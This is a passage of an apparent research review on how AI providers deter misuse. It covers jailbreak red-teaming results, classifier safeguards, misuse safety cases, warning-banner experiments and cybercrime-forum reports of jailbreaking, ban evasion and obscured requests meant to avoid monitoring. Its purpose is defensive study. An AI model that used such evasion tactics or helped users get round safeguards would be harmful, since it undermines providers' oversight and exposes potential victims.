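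If different companies' models tend to allow and refuse the same requests, the phisher gains less by sending a failed request to another company. But this overlap helps him if he is searching for a method that gets past the controls, because a method that works on one model is then more likely to work on others. He may also be able to search on an open-weight model, without any provider watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

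The assumption that every provider blocks the same share of attempts is further from reality. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested flagship models from four developers in July 2026 against readily available kinds of jailbreak, using requests about weapons and hacking. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one field. A random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated cost of finding one varied more than a hundredfold between models. The tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still have weaknesses.

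Differences in strictness between providers give the phisher a better chance than the 40 percent figure suggests. If nine providers blocked everything and the tenth blocked half, the average would still be 95 percent, but he would get through half the time. If he knew which provider was weakest, he would need only one request. When failures are independent, his chance of success for any given average is lowest if all ten providers are equally strict.

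### Why one developer may be too permissive

A permissive provider can emerge even if every developer means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models N agents who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each agent wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, but each misjudges its value by a random amount. If the step is harmful and each agent has a probability q of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

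The formula has the same form as the ten-provider calculation. In the paper's example, the step has a true value of −1 and the agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, and with four agents the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent. This can happen even though no agent is greedy or reckless, because the most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether the step is taken.

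For AI developers, the step could be releasing a model without restrictions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that if just one developer does this with an equally capable model, malicious actors can use it instead of the restricted ones. It says competitive pressure and light regulation make such disagreement more likely. Bostrom and colleagues' model leaves out commercial motives, so it may understate the problem for companies that compete for users.

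The ten-provider calculation concerns filters that miss requests their owners wanted to block. The curse arises from decisions about how much access to offer, so better filters would do little about it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position act alone less readily than their own judgement would suggest. They could pool their evidence, hold a majority vote or set themselves a higher bar for acting. In one version of the model with four agents, each should act only if it estimates the value of acting at more than 1, rather than more than zero. Joint restraint has some precedent. American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 until guidelines were agreed at a conference the following February.

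The main objection also comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks acting alone, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential for other reasons that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against them.

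The objection has some force for AI models, because an open release helps defenders as well as attackers, as it did when Hugging Face's staff needed a model that would analyse attack commands. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is more serious when a step cannot be undone.

### Certainty, severity and the account ban

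Whether the phisher tries all ten providers depends on what each attempt costs him. With a 5 percent chance of success and V at 100, an attempt brings him 5 on average. At the sanction and cost used earlier, each attempt would cost him 15, so he wouldn't try at all. If a new account costs him 1 and he values the account he might lose at 2, an attempt costs him only 2, so he has reason to keep trying. Light sanctions and cheap accounts therefore make the weakest-provider problem much worse.

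In the formula, raising the chance of detection and raising the sanction are interchangeable, so a 50 percent chance of losing 20 deters exactly as much as a 5 percent chance of losing 200. Real offenders seem to respond differently. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews research on crime and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

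Five studies that Nagin finds convincing illustrate the pattern:

- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court fines.
- Under California's three-strikes law, people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a comparable group.
- Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
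- Two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over found no convincing fall in offending. In one of them, young men knew that their risk of jail had risen.

Nagin infers that making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, draws on his work to warn that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

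Nagin adds that being caught must have consequences unpleasant enough to matter. Arrest often does, even before any sentence, because people can lose the respect of their families or their standing at work. An account ban usually has no such effects on someone using a false name.

The certainty of a ban is also easy to overestimate. Nagin describes the certainty of punishment as the product of several probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. For a ban to work as a punishment, the classifier has to flag the phisher, the provider has to act on the flag, and the ban has to keep him out. If, for illustration, the chances of these steps were 80, 70 and 50 percent, his chance of being kept out would be only 28 percent. Even that would hardly deter him if he needed the model for one afternoon and the ban came a week later.

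A provider could therefore close phishers' accounts quite reliably and still deter few of them. If they can open another account or go to another company, a ban adds little to c and is barely a sanction. A software firm whose product depends on Claude has far more to lose, so the threat of a ban is more likely to deter it.

Providers could make bans harder to escape by recognising banned users who return or by telling one another whom they have banned. They might also deter more people by making detection visible. According to the National Institute of Justice, police deter crime when they make criminals think they are more likely to be caught. Its evidence comes mostly from prisons and street policing, however, and experiments with online warnings and takedowns test the idea more directly. A phisher abroad may also rightly think that the police will never reach him, however good the provider's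 monitoring is.

### A safety case built on effort

A provider could try to estimate the effect of its controls without assuming that fear deters misusers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating how much time the safeguards add for a misuser and how many people would be willing to spend it. It counts even account bans as lost time.

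A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to help with serious harm, or that the model has the ability but safeguards keep the risk low. Clymer and colleagues work through the second kind of argument for a hypothetical developer that wants to keep the expected harm from its assistant below a set threshold.

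The misusers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers, and the developer grades each answer against what the model would have said without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

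Bans would interrupt testing, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team cannot use, which might include stolen documents.

The developer converts these times into risk by estimating how a novice's chance of success grows with time, first with no assistant and then with an assistant that has no safeguards. If a novice sends Q requests a day, r requests would take him r/Q days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds a further E(r) days. The model then assumes

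p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success before and after the developer adds safeguards. In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a novice using an unprotected assistant needs 60 days to reach a 10 percent chance of success, and that safeguards raise this to 90 days. If half of all novices would persist for 60 days but only a fifth for 90, the safeguards cut the share who reach a 10 percent chance from 50 to 20 percent.

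The full model makes this calculation for every length of time. The risk in each situation is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after t days, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. The assistant's uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. In the phisher's terms, Clymer and colleagues measure how far safeguards raise c and then ask experts how many people will still pay it.

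The estimate goes out of date once the public can look for weaknesses, because one person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release, lets it buy jailbreaks on black markets, and promises to fix a dangerous weakness or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example figures, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to make use of it. The one-month deadline is short enough in that case, although Clymer and colleagues call it arbitrary.

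The paper on the uplift model lists six assumptions behind it and accepts that some are false, but argues that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts each year, a, is probably the hardest to defend. Whether the phisher makes an attempt at all depends on p and c, and an AI assistant changes both. An assistant that makes a scheme look feasible may attract people who would never have started. The developer could choose a high value for a, but it can't tell what is high enough without knowing how many people the assistant might tempt. The simulation has the same weakness, because it assumes that the release of a jailbreak leaves the rate of attempts unchanged, although news that one works could well encourage more people to try.

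Clymer and colleagues also assume that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. This leaves out fear of the police, which is cautious because deterrence is then not counted as a benefit of the safeguards. But it could also understate the risk, because D is the same with and without the assistant, which leaves out any help that makes a successful attack more destructive.

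The argument covers only slow attempts by novices. For anyone else, such as a well-funded group, a developer has to rely on expert judgement that the assistant's help would not add too much risk. The paper also leaves fast harms as an open problem, because a response that takes up to a month cannot stop an attack that takes days. That alone excludes the phisher, who may need only a few emails and an afternoon.

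Displacement also makes uplift harder to interpret. Uplift compares a world with the developer's assistant to a world without it, so it can be low because the safeguards are good or because rival models already offer similar help. Ten developers could each show that their own assistant adds little risk while misusers still get substantial help from the ten together. A regulator concerned with total harm would need an estimate for the whole market.

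Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it more helpful than no model. Its inputs differ greatly in quality. Red teams can measure how long it takes to defeat safeguards, and continued testing can improve that estimate. But the figures for how many people will attempt serious harm, and how long they will persist, come from expert surveys, and more red-teaming would not make them more reliable.

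## Experiments on safeguards, uplift and deterrence

Researchers have spent thousands of hours testing whether safeguards block harmful requests, but they have run few trials measuring how much less people can do without access. Most experiments on fear of detection involved people who weren't using AI.

### Paying people to break the safeguards

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of blocking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that the company trained on examples a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through.

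Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no participant had got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some did extract harmful information. One apparent success came from a software fault that let some text through after the prototype's classifier had flagged it.

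Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon has many questions and can't check the answers, and so needs a technique that works every time. A system could pass a test for universal jailbreaks and still write a phishing email.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and tested it with automated attacks. It refused over 95 percent of the attacks, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. On real traffic, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. This overhead was tolerable, but the strong result against human attackers came from the earlier prototype.

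Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to achieve both with one system. They first tested a version of the 2025 design built on smaller models. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got the protected model to answer every target question in half the detail of an unprotected model. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours' work each.

The replacement, an "exchange classifier", evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. It was harder to evade but needed 50 percent more compute. Anthropic reduced the compute needed by screening traffic first with a lighter check. In the final system, this check uses signals the main model has already computed while writing its answer, and it passes only about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier.

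The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
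| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the 2025 design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1 percent, which removes one of the main commercial reasons for leaving safeguards out. Refusals are rare, at one request in 2,000. That figure includes justified refusals, so wrongful ones must be rarer still. But it is an average over all traffic, and biologists probably meet refusals more often, since the low-compute check flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

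The gain in strength is less certain. The final system had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on only one weakness. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage system, testers making 198,000 attempts would have had a nearly even chance of finding at most one. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

The results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but that is less than one person's working year, and a well-funded group could spend longer.

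Even a successful attack can leave the misuser with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the 2025 design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one and 32.3 percent under the other. In the phisher's calculation, the safeguards would have lowered p even when he got past them. The large gap between the two results suggests that a patient attacker could look for an attack that reduces accuracy less.

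### How long experts need

Government testers have had more success than Anthropic's paid volunteers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

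The effort needed to bypass safeguards increased between two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. For the second, experts took more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. The misuse safety case in the previous section requires this kind of measurement as an input.

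The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this testing, reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. More capable models were hardly any harder to break than weaker ones. The institute concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work the company puts into it, so a phisher faces a much weaker barrier than a would-be bioterrorist, even on the same model.

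Later findings are mixed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a poor measure of difficulty. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is much longer than the ten minutes needed in the earlier test, so companies may have begun to defend against hacking as seriously as against biological misuse, although the two tests may have used different standards of success.

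All these figures measure how hard it is to get an answer. Checking an answer for the expected technical details doesn't show whether a beginner could carry out the instructions, and the institute warns that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk.

### What people lose without access

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The participants were 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without written procedures, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They tried to make a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

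The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

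Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers fitted a single statistical model to the results of every task. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

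The internet-only group can represent people whom every provider has refused access. On the central estimate, refusal by every provider would cut a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 30 percent. The interval runs from a 62 percent cut to a 35 percent increase.

The trial probably overstates what one company can achieve by refusing someone, because its organisers took away all the models, including the ones a refused person would try next.

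The trial also can't establish that denying access is unimportant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a worrying effect.

The experiment used models from summer 2025, and developers can fix some of their weaknesses. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, apparently because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. A model that makes fewer errors, or that can watch a novice work and correct mistakes, might produce a very different result.

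Denying access to a model may hinder skilled people more or less than it hinders novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts get more from a model because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so denial would hinder them more. But experts also have better alternatives, such as colleagues and textbooks. The trial did not include experts, and it left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, where a real attacker might need help or get caught.

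No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The UK AI Security Institute has reported a larger effect on a narrower task, writing a procedure for recovering a virus. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible procedure compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The probability of success rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 percent of the AI group would have.

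The two findings are compatible because writing a workable plan and carrying it out by hand are different skills. Denying access may therefore matter most where the product is itself text or code. Phishing emails and malware require no laboratory skill, so laboratory trials provide little evidence about how much a phisher would lose without access to a model.

### Warnings to people breaking the rules

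No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling randomly chosen AI users that they are being watched reduces how often they attempt misuse. In the nearest chatbot experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a model that took their side, and some of them saw a banner warning about this. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. These users had nothing to hide, so the study is relevant here only because it shows that people can read and believe a warning without acting on it.

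Experiments on computer intruders come closer to the phisher's situation. Researchers at a large American university put decoy computers on the internet, waited for people to break in, and showed a warning to a random half of the intruders. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014), the warning threatened civil and criminal penalties and mentioned passing evidence to the police. It shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. It shortened repeat visits by less on computers with fast connections, which are more useful to an attacker.

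Two later trials found less effect. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, describes one in which intruders broke into 660 decoy computers over seven months. The message "This system is under continuous surveillance", displayed on about half of the machines, had no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands or returned. In a third trial, on 502 computers, a longer legal warning had no significant effect on whether intruders looked through files or changed who could open them. CrimeSolutions rates such banners "Ineffective", apart from the small effect on the length of visits.

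The researchers had expected what criminologists call restrictive deterrence, in which an offender continues but changes his behaviour to lower the risk of getting caught. A shorter visit fits this description. A similar response could be a problem for an AI provider, since a phisher who notices a warning might send fewer requests from each account and become harder to detect.

These results may understate the effect a credible threat could have. In the seven-month trial, intruders typed commands in fewer than half of the recorded visits, and some of the other visits may have come from automated programs that never read the banner. Intruders who did read it had little reason to think a university could find them, whereas a verified member of a trusted-access programme would be much easier to find.

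Warnings worked much better on people who were less committed. Prichard and his colleagues built a bodybuilding website for young Australian men and placed fake advertisements on it. The first trial, reported in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), advertised "barely legal" pornography as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Of 100 men who clicked and saw no warning, 73 percent tried to enter the advertised site. Of 99 who first read a warning that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest, 48 percent did. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points.

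The second trial advertised free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 60 percent of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43 percent of those who saw a text stating that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 38 percent of those who saw the same text with an animation. CrimeSolutions rates this kind of warning "Effective".

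Fear of the police may explain only part of the effect. Later experiments with the same method found that messages offering confidential therapy turned away about as many men as threats did. An unexpected full-screen message may work by interrupting someone acting on impulse and giving him a moment to reconsider. If so, similar messages would help an AI provider deter a curious teenager who asks how to write a virus, but not a phisher who has already bought his list of targets.

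The two trials also do not show what the men did next. The researchers recorded only one click on one site, so they would have counted a man who turned back as restrained even if he found similar material elsewhere within a minute.

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on warnings, tested people who had already taken steps to hide their locations by using the Tor network. It was run with Ahmia, a Tor search engine that blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning instead. For 70 days in 2025, Ahmia tried a neutral message and eight new ones, some about arrest and others about harm to children or the user's own distress.

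The share of warnings that led to a click on a link to help rose from 8.73 percent before the campaign to 15.67 percent during it. Part of the rise probably came from a clearer page design, because even the neutral message reached 12.17 percent on the days Ahmia assigned messages at random. The messages about harm to children worked best. But no message, including those that mentioned arrest, detectably reduced banned searches.

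Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that threats of tracing do little to deter people on a network built to prevent it. They also note that banned searches had already fallen by 57.7 percent between 2017 and 2024, after Ahmia began blocking them and showing warnings, so the people still searching may have been the hardest to discourage. Ahmia counts searches and does not track individual users, so the earlier fall could include both people who stopped searching and people who switched to another search engine.

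### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

The trade in denial-of-service attacks offers evidence on a whole market of misusers. Websites called booters, which typically charge a few tens of dollars a month, flood a chosen target with traffic until it goes offline. Most of their customers lack the skill to do this themselves, so like the phisher they depend on someone else's service.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared the number of attacks before and after several police interventions. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018 the FBI took down a group of sites at once and made arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Closing the section of a hacking forum where booters advertised reduced attacks for 13 weeks.

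From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency tried warnings alone, buying search advertisements that told people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. British attack numbers stopped growing while American numbers continued to rise. This was not a randomised trial, and something else may have differed between the two countries, but the result suggests that a warning can work when it reaches young or inexperienced customers before they buy anything.

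Later takedowns had a shorter effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied an international operation that began in December 2022. Its first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but for six weeks at most, and a second wave achieved little. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. The returning sites had lost most of their visitors, so the police did hurt individual sellers, but the market as a whole recovered.

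These figures count attacks across the whole market, so they account for customers who switched booters, which the trials of warnings could not do. They don't translate directly into an estimate for AI. Police removed the sellers of a purely criminal service, whereas an AI provider removes a few bad customers from a legitimate one while its competitors keep operating. Customers also lose access to a booter when the site goes down, but someone who has downloaded a model keeps it.

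An AI provider could test deterrence directly by randomly assigning accounts that its classifiers had flagged once to three groups. One group would see a notice that staff may review their stored conversations, another would see a notice that didn't mention surveillance, and the third would see no notice. The provider would then compare how many accounts in each group were flagged again. Including the second group would help separate the effect of fear from that of being interrupted. The provider would still have to work out how many of the accounts that were not flagged again belonged to people who had moved elsewhere.

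## What is observed of misusers' behaviour

People who want to use AI for crime swap advice on online forums. They post jailbreaks, complain about refusals and recommend other tools, so these posts give some idea of what people do when a provider turns them away. Providers' reports on accounts they have closed also cover state agencies and organised gangs, which seldom discuss their work in public.

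### Frustration on cybercrime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* They searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025.

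Software sorted the threads into 122 topics by similarity of content. Eleven concerned AI, and none drew more than 100 new threads in a month. The true numbers are probably higher, because the software left many threads unsorted, including 44 percent of the threads on one site's AI boards.

Thread counts can't show whether a jailbreak worked, so the researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random, took another 300 from across the topics, and used a language model to select 2,603 that discussed coding or hacking with AI. These 2,603 threads were longer and more detailed, but Hughes and colleagues warn that on their own they would have given a "wholly misleading" picture. The other two samples included far more common uses of AI that were entirely absent from the model's selection.

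In the early threads, users reported some success in jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024, many were frustrated because working jailbreaks had become hard to find and most lasted only a few days or a week. However, many users thought models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less strict than American ones. People then began sharing established jailbreaks for open-weight models. These jailbreaks keep working because no company can update a copy of a model on someone else's computer. But users found open-weight models weaker and slower, and needed substantial computing power to run them.

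Hughes and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that guardrails (refusals and filters) make it harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale. They don't claim that guardrails stop a determined attacker. These forum users' only alternative was weak, so even those who switched to it probably achieved less.

Having to keep finding new jailbreaks is a bigger burden for a gang that sends messages every day than for a phisher who needs the model for one afternoon.

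The frustration may also partly reflect what people are willing to post. Providers read these forums, so anyone who publishes a working jailbreak risks having it blocked. Skilled users therefore have good reason to keep theirs private, and a forum could show few working jailbreaks even if its best-informed members had many.

A decline in forum discussion is hard to interpret. Talk of "Dark AI", chatbots sold for crime, has declined since early 2024, and Hughes and colleagues found little sign that these products had been useful. Talk of using AI to write articles for spam websites also declined, but they suggest this was because the method worked and people no longer needed to discuss it. The evidence on jailbreaks is firmer because users said outright that they were struggling, but it comes from people who ask for help in public.

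Prices may be a better measure. In 2023 one forum user offered to make fake nude images of real women with AI for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues argue that a market for such images suggests mainstream models were not producing them freely, and propose tracking the price to gauge how well guardrails work. If they are right, the price should have fallen after early 2026, when untrained users could make sexualised images of real people with xAI's Grok.

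### How much novices lose

A model's refusal restrains a novice only if its answer would have helped, and many forum users got little help even when they had access. They complained that models produced unusable code without an expert's guidance. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and no sign that beginners had learned to build working tools from jailbroken models.

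Beginners already had an easier route than asking a chatbot, because forums are full of ready-made scripts, which sellers eventually give away once they become less effective. When a chatbot refuses a novice, his alternative is often one of these scripts rather than another AI model. If he uses it, the refusal has barely hindered him and his victims are no safer.

The people who did benefit from AI mostly knew how to program already. They used it to find errors or write routine code, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. One user had spent an hour looking for a script to download and sort emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. These tasks don't require a jailbreak, so refusals hardly affect a criminal who can break a project into ordinary programming tasks.

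Misusers adopted AI most for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which require large amounts of plausible text. One spammer described writing a paragraph and asking ChatGPT to expand it in the same style, exactly the request an honest blogger might send. At least until the end of 2025, guardrails therefore seem to have been most effective against the uses that helped criminals least.

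Guardrails may be one reason AI helped so little with hacking. A strong model without restrictions might have been far more useful than anything these users tried. The forum evidence can't settle this, because jailbroken models were often older or weaker as well as less restricted. It does suggest that removing refusals from the models then available would not have turned most beginners into capable hackers.

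Some forum users try to influence what mainstream chatbots tell other people by planting material on sites such as Reddit, which the chatbots then draw on. This doesn't require an account with the chatbot's provider. A University of Edinburgh summary of the research mentions early success with this method. One user claimed to control more than 30 percent of the sources a chatbot used on his subject, but said this had brought him no extra visitors.

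### Fear of monitoring

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) looked at fewer conversations but included forums that vet their members. They worked with Flare Systems, which collects posts from criminal forums. From 12,707 search results for January to July 2025, they kept 163 threads from 21 forums, containing 2,264 messages. They rated about a third of the threads as showing a high level of technical skill.

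These users largely agreed with those in the Cambridge archive. They saw locally run models as freer but weaker than commercial ones, and one claimed that a home computer would never provide even 1 percent of a commercial model's speed, power and depth. They described Claude as difficult to jailbreak and DeepSeek as easier. Dupont and colleagues tested none of these claims.

A second motive for leaving hosted services in the study was privacy. Some users valued local models because nobody could watch what they typed, so monitoring can push people to local models even when a hosted model would not have refused them. Experienced members widely believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. One advised others to "always think that you have been summoned to the police station" when opening a new conversation with an AI.

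He advised them to remove confidential details, even folder names, from their questions rather than to stop. Others recommended wording requests as obscurely as possible. These tactics resemble the restrictive deterrence that researchers looked for among computer intruders, and they make misuse harder to detect.

These users seem to have been more preoccupied with refusals than with surveillance. Of the passages the researchers coded by subject, 12.8 percent were about jailbreaking and 3.2 percent were about fears over operational security, the criminals' term for avoiding detection. This comparison may understate deterrence, since someone frightened into giving up has little reason to keep posting about AI. Dupont and colleagues also point out that police and security analysts join these forums under false identities and have to post regularly to seem credible. Some of the warnings about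 the police may have come from them.

### Accounts and criminal chatbots for sale

Providers' bans are less effective if banned users can buy another account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots, along with requests for help in evading bans. But many users had reached their usage limits and wanted a cheaper subscription, so the size of this market isn't a measure of how many buyers had been banned.

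Dupont and colleagues quote an offer to sell Google accounts for $80 each, with a subscription worth $250 a month included. At that price, a phisher who expected to be banned would treat losing the account as a modest business expense, and he would avoid having it in his own name. However, $80 was the asking price, and such an account might be stolen or stop working soon after the sale.

Hughes and colleagues report that phone farms became more prominent on the forums in the first half of 2026. A phone farm is a collection of real handsets that one person controls, used to get round device-based restrictions. Replacing a phone costs more than creating an email address, so device checks at least make it more expensive to return after being blocked.

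Misusers can also buy a chatbot made for crime. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 forum threads, with names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, and found that experienced members dismissed many of them as scams or marketing stunts. Buyers worried that a seller might steal passwords the buyers had stolen, or that the police were running the service. This mistrust makes it harder to leave a legitimate provider. Dupont and colleagues suggest that the police could increase this mistrust by flooding the forums with bogus products.

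Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* explains that many AI products sold to criminals pass requests to a mainstream model and add a jailbreak. A phisher who pays for one may still be using the model that refused him, through the seller's account. The provider's filters can still act on his requests, and if the provider closes the seller's account, all the seller's customers lose access at once.

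When the apparent developers of one much-publicised product withdrew it, they similarly admitted that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. The security company ReliaQuest also finds that the underground market is mainly for access to existing models, because building a reliable criminal one is difficult and expensive. The finding makes the danger look smaller, although security companies profit from fear of cybercrime.

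### What organised groups did after a refusal

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest documented case of a misuser turning to other means after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

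They also described a much larger effort to silence critics of China, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the organisation's own computers. A single refusal could do little to stop an organisation with those resources. It may still have delayed the planners or made their operation worse, but OpenAI could not compare the operation with the one its model would have designed.

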